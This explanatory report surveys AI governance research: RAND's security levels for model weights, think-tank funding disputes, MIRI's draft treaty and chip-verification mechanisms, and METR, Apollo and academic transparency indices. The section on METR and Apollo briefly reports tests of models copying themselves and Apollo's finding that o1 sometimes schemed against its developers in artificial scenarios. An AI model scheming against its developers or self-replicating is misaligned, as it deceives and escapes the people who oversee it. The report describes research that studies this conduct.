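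Staff also move into government and back. Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and now runs RAND. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes such moves easier by letting universities and nonprofits lend people to the government.

### RAND and the theft of model weights

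RAND has advised the US government since the 1940s, and some of its work for the Pentagon is classified. Its AI research now takes place in the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which RAND created on 1 October 2025 by merging a centre for technology and security policy with one for biological threats and emerging technologies. CAST has about 75 full-time staff, according to the RAND job advertisement *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about half as many people.

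CAST's subjects include AI security, chips, energy and biological risks. It also runs a testing programme called Canary with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the RAND interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), CAST director Sella Nevo said that adding AI agents to evaluations had revealed many abilities that testers had missed.

Nevo was also the first author of *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examined how companies could stop attackers of different strengths from stealing a frontier model. The report focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than some other secrets. Weights fill terabytes of storage and few employees need to copy them, whereas an engineer can remember a model's design.

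The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and four more were former employees of such companies. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, and two studied insider threats.

The experts helped sort attackers into five categories. The weakest are amateurs, followed by professional criminals looking for easy targets, then organised crime groups and malicious insiders. The top two are the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies and their highest-priority operations.

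The authors then listed 38 ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Readers cannot check the testimony about secret cases, but without it the list would have left out some methods that states use. A university group without ties to the security agencies would have struggled to collect that testimony.

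Next, the experts estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Some gave only ranges or comments, so the authors used judgement to set each score instead of a strict average. They disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

These scores helped determine the five security levels, each of which describes the protection a company needs against the matching category of attacker. If a method scored 1 for everyone up to organised criminals but 3 for a state's routine operations, the defence against it would belong in Level 4. Further consultation led to changes in the levels, such as adding a second defence in case the first failed.

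The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, so Levels 4 and 5, which matter most for national security, are based on the least settled estimates. Those estimates may also be too low, since many of the national-security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Who uses the security levels

RAND says Nevo's work on securing model weights set a standard that many frontier developers now use. Google is one of them, but it has adopted less of the standard than RAND's description suggests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends RAND's security Level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and Level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. For models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends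 "Security Level 2+", which Google created by adding protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's Level 2.

Google adopted the goals of RAND's security levels but not the measures RAND listed for reaching them. It may also accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better. Two companies could therefore claim the same level with different defences. RAND had warned that its measures were not a complete standard.

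RAND judged in the report that companies could not yet defend themselves against the most capable states without help from the national-security community. Anthropic cited that judgement to explain why it might be unable to reach the highest levels of protection alone.

Other groups are now trying to write a full standard. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies, chip makers and data centres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the task force's standard, was published in May 2026 and credits RAND with the terminology. Two months later NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on data-centre security. One session on the agenda (NIST, 2026) included a RAND talk on an "SL3 Standard", a task force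 talk on Level 5, and a talk by a CAISI official on a framework for such standards. RAND and the task force were speaking to officials who work on the same problem, though their place on the programme does not mean that the government has adopted the scale.

RAND has also applied the method to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which are harder to protect because a researcher can give them away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and again proposes five security levels. At the top two, a company might have to isolate its facilities and restrict remote work, travel and communication, which would make ordinary research much harder.

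A further RAND report described four options for enforcement. The government could impose security standards on developers of high-risk models, or require authorisation only for companies that sell to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify its members. The loosest option is self-regulation, with the government sharing intelligence and technical expertise. RAND has thus gone from describing the threat in technical terms to setting out options for legislators.

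### GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is smaller than RAND and gives individual researchers more discretion. It began at the University of Oxford, published its first research agenda in 2018, and became independent in 2021. It is now an American charity with a British subsidiary.

A 2025 GovAI job advertisement, *Research Fellow*, lists technical governance alongside risk management, regulation, economics and forecasting. The technical work includes the governance of compute and AI agents. GovAI also credits former Research Scholars, who spend a year there, with helping to define technical AI governance as a field.

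GovAI's Research Fellows have two-year contracts and considerable freedom to choose their projects. They can publish a result as a journal article, a policy memo or a blog post. GovAI expects its researchers to do their own policy engagement, while RAND has advertised for a specialist to lead it. This probably lets a GovAI researcher respond quickly to a new question, but it also makes the work's influence depend more on that person's contacts.

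GovAI puts much of its effort into training people. It runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. In London, fellows on the research track choose their own projects, while those on the applied track work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partners. These partners have included AISI, FAR.AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Some Research Scholars have gone on secondment to governments. GovAI also offers a free, part-time 12-week course for people who already work in American policy.

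GovAI alumni have gone on to work for the American, British and EU governments, AI companies and other think tanks, including RAND. Others have founded organisations such as Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for frontier developers. GovAI now offers people who want to start such a project a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from partner funders.

### Politics and wording

Several other Washington think tanks work on the same technical problems, but they write for different political audiences.

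The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) often presents its technical proposals as national security measures. Its *After Mythos* treats hardware security as part of a competition between states. It recommends research on tamper-resistant hardware, a small trial of running AI models under advanced security, and having the NSA help frontier developers detect threats. It also recommends gathering more intelligence on how adversaries develop and use AI, and warns that China is only seven to eight months behind.

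Georgetown University's CSET does more to explain what other governments are doing. It translated the Chinese safety standard for generative AI, and its article on the EU's code of practice describes how developers can comply with the safety chapter and suggests that the code may indicate future global norms. American readers who dislike European regulation can use such a guide without agreeing that the United States should copy the law.

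The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) specialises in defence and foreign policy. It takes no institutional position on policy questions, so its researchers can make recommendations that the organisation does not have to defend. One of them, Paul Scharre, has argued for licensing advanced AI, according to Bordelon's Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Another, Josh Wallin, was one of the two peer reviewers of RAND's report on model weights.

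The Institute for Progress (IFP), which campaigns for faster scientific and technological progress, published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan for reaching the highest security level by Nevo, RAND's director of AI research. It proposes a national programme to secure hardware, software, staff and buildings against theft and sabotage. The 2024 report covered measures for companies, while the IFP plan focuses on protecting "America's strategic AI assets" and presents the highest level as an option for the country to have ready rather than a duty for developers.

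The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which is on the political right, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" on 2 November 2026, within about two months of Trump's order that the executive branch use the new term. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond argued that today's AI agents need their own laws and concepts because they differ so much from chess engines and spam filters. The announcement compared the change to the renaming of the Gulf of America and offered a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI". But Hammond advised the administration to use the new term only for frontier systems, a mild criticism of the order, which replaced the old term everywhere. Much of FAI's technical work would fit at RAND. For example, FAI examined in one report where common security standards fail for data centres that train frontier models.

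### The dispute over shared funding

Several of these organisations have taken money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously.

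In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring, which Matheny could spend at his discretion on AI and biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $97 million since 2019, almost all of CSET's funding, and had made several grants to CNAS. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

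Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that these experts would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing, which several of them supported, would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

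Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would cost the largest companies most, because start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. RAND and CSET both said that funders had no control over their findings, and RAND added that analysts could study both catastrophic risks and current harms. Horizon denied that it selected fellows for their beliefs. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued "ideological diversity".

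One episode at RAND supports the complaint about openness. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, later a co-author of the model-weights report, emailed a licensing proposal to several people at another policy network. Alstott claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff, but asked the people on the email to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final. Alstott had also stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report, so congressional staff were getting a RAND researcher's advice without the review and funding disclosure that RAND promises for its publications.

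In December 2023, another Politico article, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, linked RAND to President Biden's executive order on AI and reported that some RAND employees were worried about its funding from Open Philanthropy.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, complained to federal agencies that experts on loan might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Government documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) only partly support his argument. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in CSET's Ben Buchanan, who later helped design the controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic later supported those controls. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the donor was not paying for a White House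 official. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

None of this reporting shows that a funder changed a finding. There is much stronger evidence that funders influence which subjects get money and staff, since Open Philanthropy gave its RAND grants for particular subjects. Readers can also have trouble tracing the money behind a particular study. *Securing AI Model Weights* credits only "gifts from RAND supporters", though RAND publishes a list of its funders elsewhere. The acknowledgements also thank Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president. The report recommends that companies like Anthropic spend more on security, so it doesn't seem to be a favour to them, but the connection is relevant to the report's independence.

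Shared funding also makes one organisation's praise for another less informative. 80,000 Hours recommends both RAND and CSET to people who want to do AI policy research, and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This addressed the accusation that he would profit personally, but it tied the charity's wealth to Anthropic's value.

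The dispute became more partisan in 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for spreading AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. In October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, accused effective altruists of using philanthropies, research nonprofits and political action committees to build support for a government-imposed slowdown. A month later, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) made almost the opposite accusation, that the movement had grown too close to AI companies.

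Future funding may depend even more on those companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) put the next wave of this philanthropy at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two stock-market listings. In November, after Anthropic had listed its shares, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how exposed AI safety funders were to a crash in which the leading developers lost 80% of their value. In such a crash, RAND would still have its government contracts, but a think tank that relies on these donors might have to cut staff.

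## Why have alignment research nonprofits founded technical governance teams?

Some nonprofits were founded to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and later hired staff to work on rules, verification and oversight. They now also advise decision-makers, which is the main purpose of think tanks such as RAND. MIRI made this change mainly because it lost hope that alignment researchers would succeed in time. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour, and they took up policy because someone has to decide what should happen after a bad test result.

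### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, but by the end of 2020 MIRI's Nate Soares had written that the programme had "largely failed".

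In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained why MIRI next put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) described the objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

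Bourgon admitted that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other known plan was even less likely to work. This argument depends on MIRI's pessimism about alignment, so someone who thinks alignment research is going fairly well has little reason to accept it. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. A MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that the institute's long-term strength was research and that it should do more technical work to support regulation.

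MIRI's fallback was for governments not ready for a moratorium to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Designing one requires the kind of technical work the dissenting staff member wanted.

### A technical governance team

Lisa Thiergart, who had joined MIRI as a research manager in 2023, founded its technical governance team in February 2024. Several of the team's researchers came from alignment. Peter Barnett, who trained as a physicist, had worked on alignment at MIRI, and Aaron Scher had managed research teams elsewhere. David Abecassis had been lead designer of the strategy video game Teamfight Tactics. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* lists the team's early comments on two US drafts, a Commerce Department rule on what AI developers should report and the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on misuse.

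The team then turned to treaties. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They examined three examples: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model. They assumed that a state with ample resources would try to cheat.

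They concluded that states could probably verify many agreements even if verification were needed very soon, although most of the methods would take years to develop. Physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras do not need chips that report their own location. But states would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

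### Limiting the connections between chips

One mechanism in the report relies on a difference between training a model and running it. In a common form of large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After each batch, they exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how much each weight should change, so that all the copies stay the same. Groups of chips that only answer users' questions don't need to exchange gradients, only to receive and send text, which is far less data. Inspectors could therefore let the chips within a small group, or pod, communicate at full speed while slowing the connections between pods.

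Scher and Thiergart calculated a possible limit from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly in pods of 128 chips. At two bytes for each weight, a full set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes. Each batch took about 6.2 seconds, so a pod would have to send and receive roughly 131 gigabytes a second. When the model is answering questions, a pod reads about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token needs at most 17 bits, for a total of about 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as answering questions.

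Someone cheating could narrow this gap. With newer training methods, pods can exchange gradients about 100 times less often, and software can compress the gradients about 100-fold. If the two reductions multiply, as Scher and Thiergart roughly assumed, training would need only 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for text but would make even this disguised training about 100 times slower. An exchange would take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes. Loading the model onto the chips would also take about 75 days, so operators would need a switch that occasionally allowed full-speed transfers.

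In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (July 2026) reported a small test, supervised by Scher, that used four chips in two machines. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering questions sent about ten kilobytes a second. The researchers then tried to evade detection by synchronising the machines only once every 500 training steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but each exchange still produced a spike far above the normal level.

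The test also showed why the limit is hard to set. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed one megabyte a second, eight times the 2024 limit. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, so the 2024 limit would have slowed a legitimate use.

The prototype is far from ready for use between rivals. Its software runs on the developer's own machines, so a dishonest developer could easily fake the readings. It also uses only four chips, too few to represent a data centre with thousands. More seriously, the mechanism works best against one kind of training, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin left to future work whether its limits would stop another kind, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, so from outside, the training could look much like ordinary use.

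### Four scenarios

In May 2025 the team set out the political strategy behind its technical work in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The paper describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, rates four dangers in each scenario, and lists about 400 research questions. One of the dangers is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with a harmful system, such as a global dictatorship.

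| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Build the means to stop frontier AI, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control it | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
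| Threat of sabotage | Rivals deter each other by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own judgement. The halt scores well largely because a successful halt would prevent anyone from building systems that people might lose control of. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, but the ratings don't show how likely it is to fail. Their case for the off switch alone is more persuasive, because a government that doubts the danger today might still want to be able to stop later.

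### The draft agreement

In November 2025, the team published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. The agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, until researchers could develop it safely, which might take decades.

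The draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. This is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws impose duties on developers rather than banning the training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Because many of them are freely available, the agreement would also limit further training of older models to 10^23 operations.

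Verification would start with the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Each country would also give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

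Inspectors would then check how countries used the chips. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to submit the code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take about a week at full speed to reach 10^22 operations, and about two years to reach 10^24, where the ban would start.

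The treaty's most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a model that once needed 10^24 operations would need only about 4 × 10^21, too few to trigger monitoring. A month after publishing the treaty, MIRI posted an analysis suggesting that developers catching up with earlier models might need one-sixtieth as much computing each year. The same fall would then take about 16 months. Faster progress strengthens the case for restricting research, but it makes the agreement depend on the part hardest to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to find out what researchers were working on.

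The draft allows sanctions against countries that break the rules or refuse to join. If sanctions failed, coalition members could take stronger steps to disrupt a dangerous project.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that Washington and Beijing lack the political will to sign such an agreement. They offer a text to have ready if leaders become alarmed, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. That is reasonable for a contingency plan, but they do not explain how leaders would come to share MIRI's view of the danger.

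A country might also sign and then cheat. In a discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for checking data centres, a reader pointed out that such checks fail if a government can build a centre that inspectors don't know about. The author agreed and said the solution was more political than technical. The treaty team proposes searching for existing chips from the start, using supply records, electricity consumption and intelligence agencies. Robi Rahman's simulations of training spread over many small clusters exposed a weakness in the treaty's definition of which clusters countries must register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how the team revised the definition to count the chips' memory as well as their speed, and estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of evasion.

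False alarms are another difficulty. A commenter on the team's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argued that a cheat could hide among them until inspectors learned to ignore warnings. A physical limit on bandwidth is less vulnerable because it slows the training whether or not anyone notices an alarm. But no single mechanism is enough, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a separate review that drew on 18 expert interviews, found little clarity about how to combine the many proposed mechanisms without creating new weak points.

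Timing may matter most. The analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that a year could be enough to put useful verification measures in place, unless an agreement starts after AI systems have begun to invent better algorithms quickly, because limits designed for today's methods might then not slow research.

Other critics reject the premises. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Most respondents therefore put it lower. The case for a halt also depends on how much it would reduce the risk and on its downsides, including the loss of AI's benefits.

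Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves, so that a short pause would be enough. The treaty proposal concedes that this might work but considers it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may not be trustworthy. It also rejects waiting for clearer signs of danger, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

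The paper acknowledges that the monitoring could help an authoritarian government, but argues that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Others are more likely to compare the treaty with the present, when most AI researchers don't have to account for their work to inspectors.

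### Work and money in 2026

In its 2026 papers, the team tried to fill gaps in the agreement. Scher examined more than 20 ways to verify limits on research, and identified whistleblower protection as one that governments could adopt without new technology. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built software that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. Naci Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that records encrypted traces of everything entering or leaving a data centre. In another paper, Barnett argued that governments that delay could lose the option of restraining AI, as chips spread and algorithms improve.

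Thiergart, who no longer leads the team, is the first author of the SL5 security standard that followed RAND's work on model weights. In 2026 the team ran a small eight-week fellowship that offered participants $1,200 a week (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*).

MIRI's finances improved unexpectedly. Its first fundraiser in six years had a $6 million target and raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the draft treaty would stop Anthropic's frontier research.

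### METR and Apollo Research

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded to work on alignment theory. In early 2023 its staff tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release to see whether the models could acquire resources and copy themselves. The models could not do so effectively, but later ones might, and a warning from such tests would be of little use if the company had no plan for responding to it. That September the group proposed that developers decide in advance which safeguards each level of dangerous ability would require, and pause if they could not provide them. Anthropic published such a policy the same month. The project became independent as METR at the end of the year, and its policy staff have since compared companies' safety policies.

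Apollo Research, founded in Britain in 2023, also started with tests for deception and later moved into governance. OpenAI gave Apollo early access to o1 in 2024, and Apollo found that the model sometimes schemed against its developers in artificial scenarios. But a test just before release doesn't cover the company's earlier internal use of the model, which may have gone on for months. In 2025 Apollo's governance researchers published a report on how companies and governments could oversee this internal use.

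METR and Apollo mostly ask what a developer should do about a particular model, while MIRI asks how states could prevent the most dangerous models from being built. METR and Apollo need access from developers, so they have a practical reason to propose rules that a company might accept. That access lets them see evidence that MIRI cannot. For example, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data, although the company redacted much of the evidence. MIRI can study chips and treaties without any company's permission, but it has less direct evidence about unreleased models.

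### Research with a mission

MIRI's independence lets it publish proposals that civil servants at a British or American government institute would probably struggle to get approved. Its proposed treaty, for example, would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and would let Chinese inspectors block an American training run. MIRI also looks for patient donors. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member explained that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail.

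The mission also narrows the work. The team studies extinction, war and dictatorship, and mentions problems such as unemployment mainly as further reasons for a halt. MIRI's job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher* asks for candidates who broadly share the institute's values and are willing to work towards an off switch. Colleagues are therefore less likely to challenge the basic strategy. MIRI's communications staff include the team's findings in a wider campaign. *MIRI Comms is hiring* describes the aim as getting "the MIRI worldview" in front of as many people as possible.

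Readers therefore have good reason to treat the team's risk ratings and its choice of questions as advocacy. They have less reason to discount the engineering, because anyone can repeat the bandwidth calculation, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin published instructions for reproducing their test. The subject also interests people outside MIRI. Scher co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report with contributors from more than 20 institutions, including Stanford, Harvard's Belfer Center and the Center for a New American Security.

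## What do university groups and machine-learning workshops contribute?

University researchers can publish unflattering findings about a named company without permission from a minister or a client. But they rarely see a model before its release, and few could afford to train a frontier model. They therefore base much of their AI governance work on publicly available information, and some argue that companies should disclose more.

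Academics advance by publishing papers that pass peer review, in which other researchers judge whether the work is sound and new. A doctoral student usually needs several within a few years. Researchers therefore get much more credit for inventing a method or building a dataset than for repeating an old test on every new model or writing guidance that only one agency will read. A regulator may need both the repeated tests and the guidance.

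### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Researchers at Stanford and three other American universities measure how secretive companies are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release.

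One indicator is whether a developer reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to evaluate the model. A model that has already seen the questions can do well from memory, so anyone relying on a company's test results needs to know about any overlap. None of the 13 companies reported this adequately.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It used AI agents to search for information and checked everything they found by hand. The whole process took a year.

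The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney got 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies disclosed especially little about training compute, which the European and Californian thresholds depend on.

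The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall probably exaggerates the loss of openness, because the team scored a different set of companies and rewrote the indicators. It also made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold, but gave no figure in 2025.

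A high score partly reflects effort, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. It also does not mean that a model is safe, because a developer can earn points by describing a practice that its critics dislike. Still, naming companies seems to put pressure on them. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The index also shows how close universities are to the industry they study. Kevin Klyman, one of its leading authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

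### A database of AI agents

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of AI agents in use, *The AI Agent Index*, and found plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about their safety. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), a team from seven universities and Concordia AI, covered fewer agents in more depth in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on a computer or website, and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and important by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more.

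The researchers recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, for a total of 1,350 entries. Each annotator handled particular kinds of fact across all the agents, so the same person judged, for example, every safety entry. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and they had to settle discrepancies in 37.

Researchers documenting AI agents found no public information for about a sixth of all entries, but for more than half of those on safety (135 of 240). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Such evaluations matter because a model that behaves well in a chat window may do damage once it can delete files or spend money. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a regulator that supervised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reach most of these products.

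Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents for their index, and a blank entry may mean only that a developer kept its results private. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of 30 sent substantive comments. The blanks could be useful to a regulator such as the EU AI Office, which can demand documents from model developers that academics can only request. The index leaves out agents that companies use only internally, so it cannot help with the problem of internal use that Apollo Research raised.

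Like the transparency index, the agent index changed its questions in its latest edition. This was reasonable because AI products had changed so much, but it makes trends hard to follow. Academic incentives probably add to the problem, since few reviewers would be impressed by a paper that only updates last year's results.

### Oxford and verification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, works more on agreements between states. It led *Verification for International AI Governance*, the report that MIRI's Aaron Scher co-wrote. Verification requires knowledge of chips, cryptography and diplomacy. Few organisations have all three, and a university is a convenient place for people from many organisations to work together. Researchers who disagree about whether to halt AI development may be more willing to put their names to an Oxford report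 than to one from MIRI.

The Initiative was also a partner in a free one-day conference in Oxford in May 2026, according to the Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*.

### A call to protect outside testers

Most academics don't have the kind of agreements that AISI has with developers. They have to test released models as ordinary customers, under terms of service that often forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. A safety test may require such attempts, and researchers who run such a test risk losing their account or being sued.

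In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, several of whom work on the transparency index, asked developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people for testing a model in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. The 2025 index turned the request into an indicator of whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against such testers. Other indicators cover rewards for reporting flaws and free credits for outside researchers to use a model.

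Developers have some reason to be cautious, because someone seeking instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. A private channel for reporting flaws would help tell the two apart, since a genuine tester would normally be willing to use it. But even a generous promise covers only models the tester can already use. It would not let an academic inspect a model's internal workings or test it before release, and a company could withdraw the promise later unless a law required it.

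### How a workshop works

A workshop is a meeting on a specialised subject, usually a day long, attached to a larger conference. ICML invites researchers to propose workshops, and those whose proposals are accepted assemble the programme, publicise it and chair the sessions. ICML accepted 44 workshops for 2026, on subjects from the theory of machine learning to its effects on society.

Workshops review papers on a tight schedule, whereas a journal can take many months. The *Call for papers* for the 2025 governance workshop at EurIPS set a submission deadline of 17 October, with decisions due by 31 October and the meeting in early December. Reviewers who have two weeks usually check a paper less thoroughly, though they may still follow strict procedures. Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers*, for a related workshop that year, allowed about three and a half weeks for review and kept authors and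 reviewers anonymous to each other.

Both workshops were non-archival, meaning that acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could still submit their papers to a journal. At EurIPS, the organisers required an in-person poster presentation for every accepted paper and invited a few authors to give short talks.

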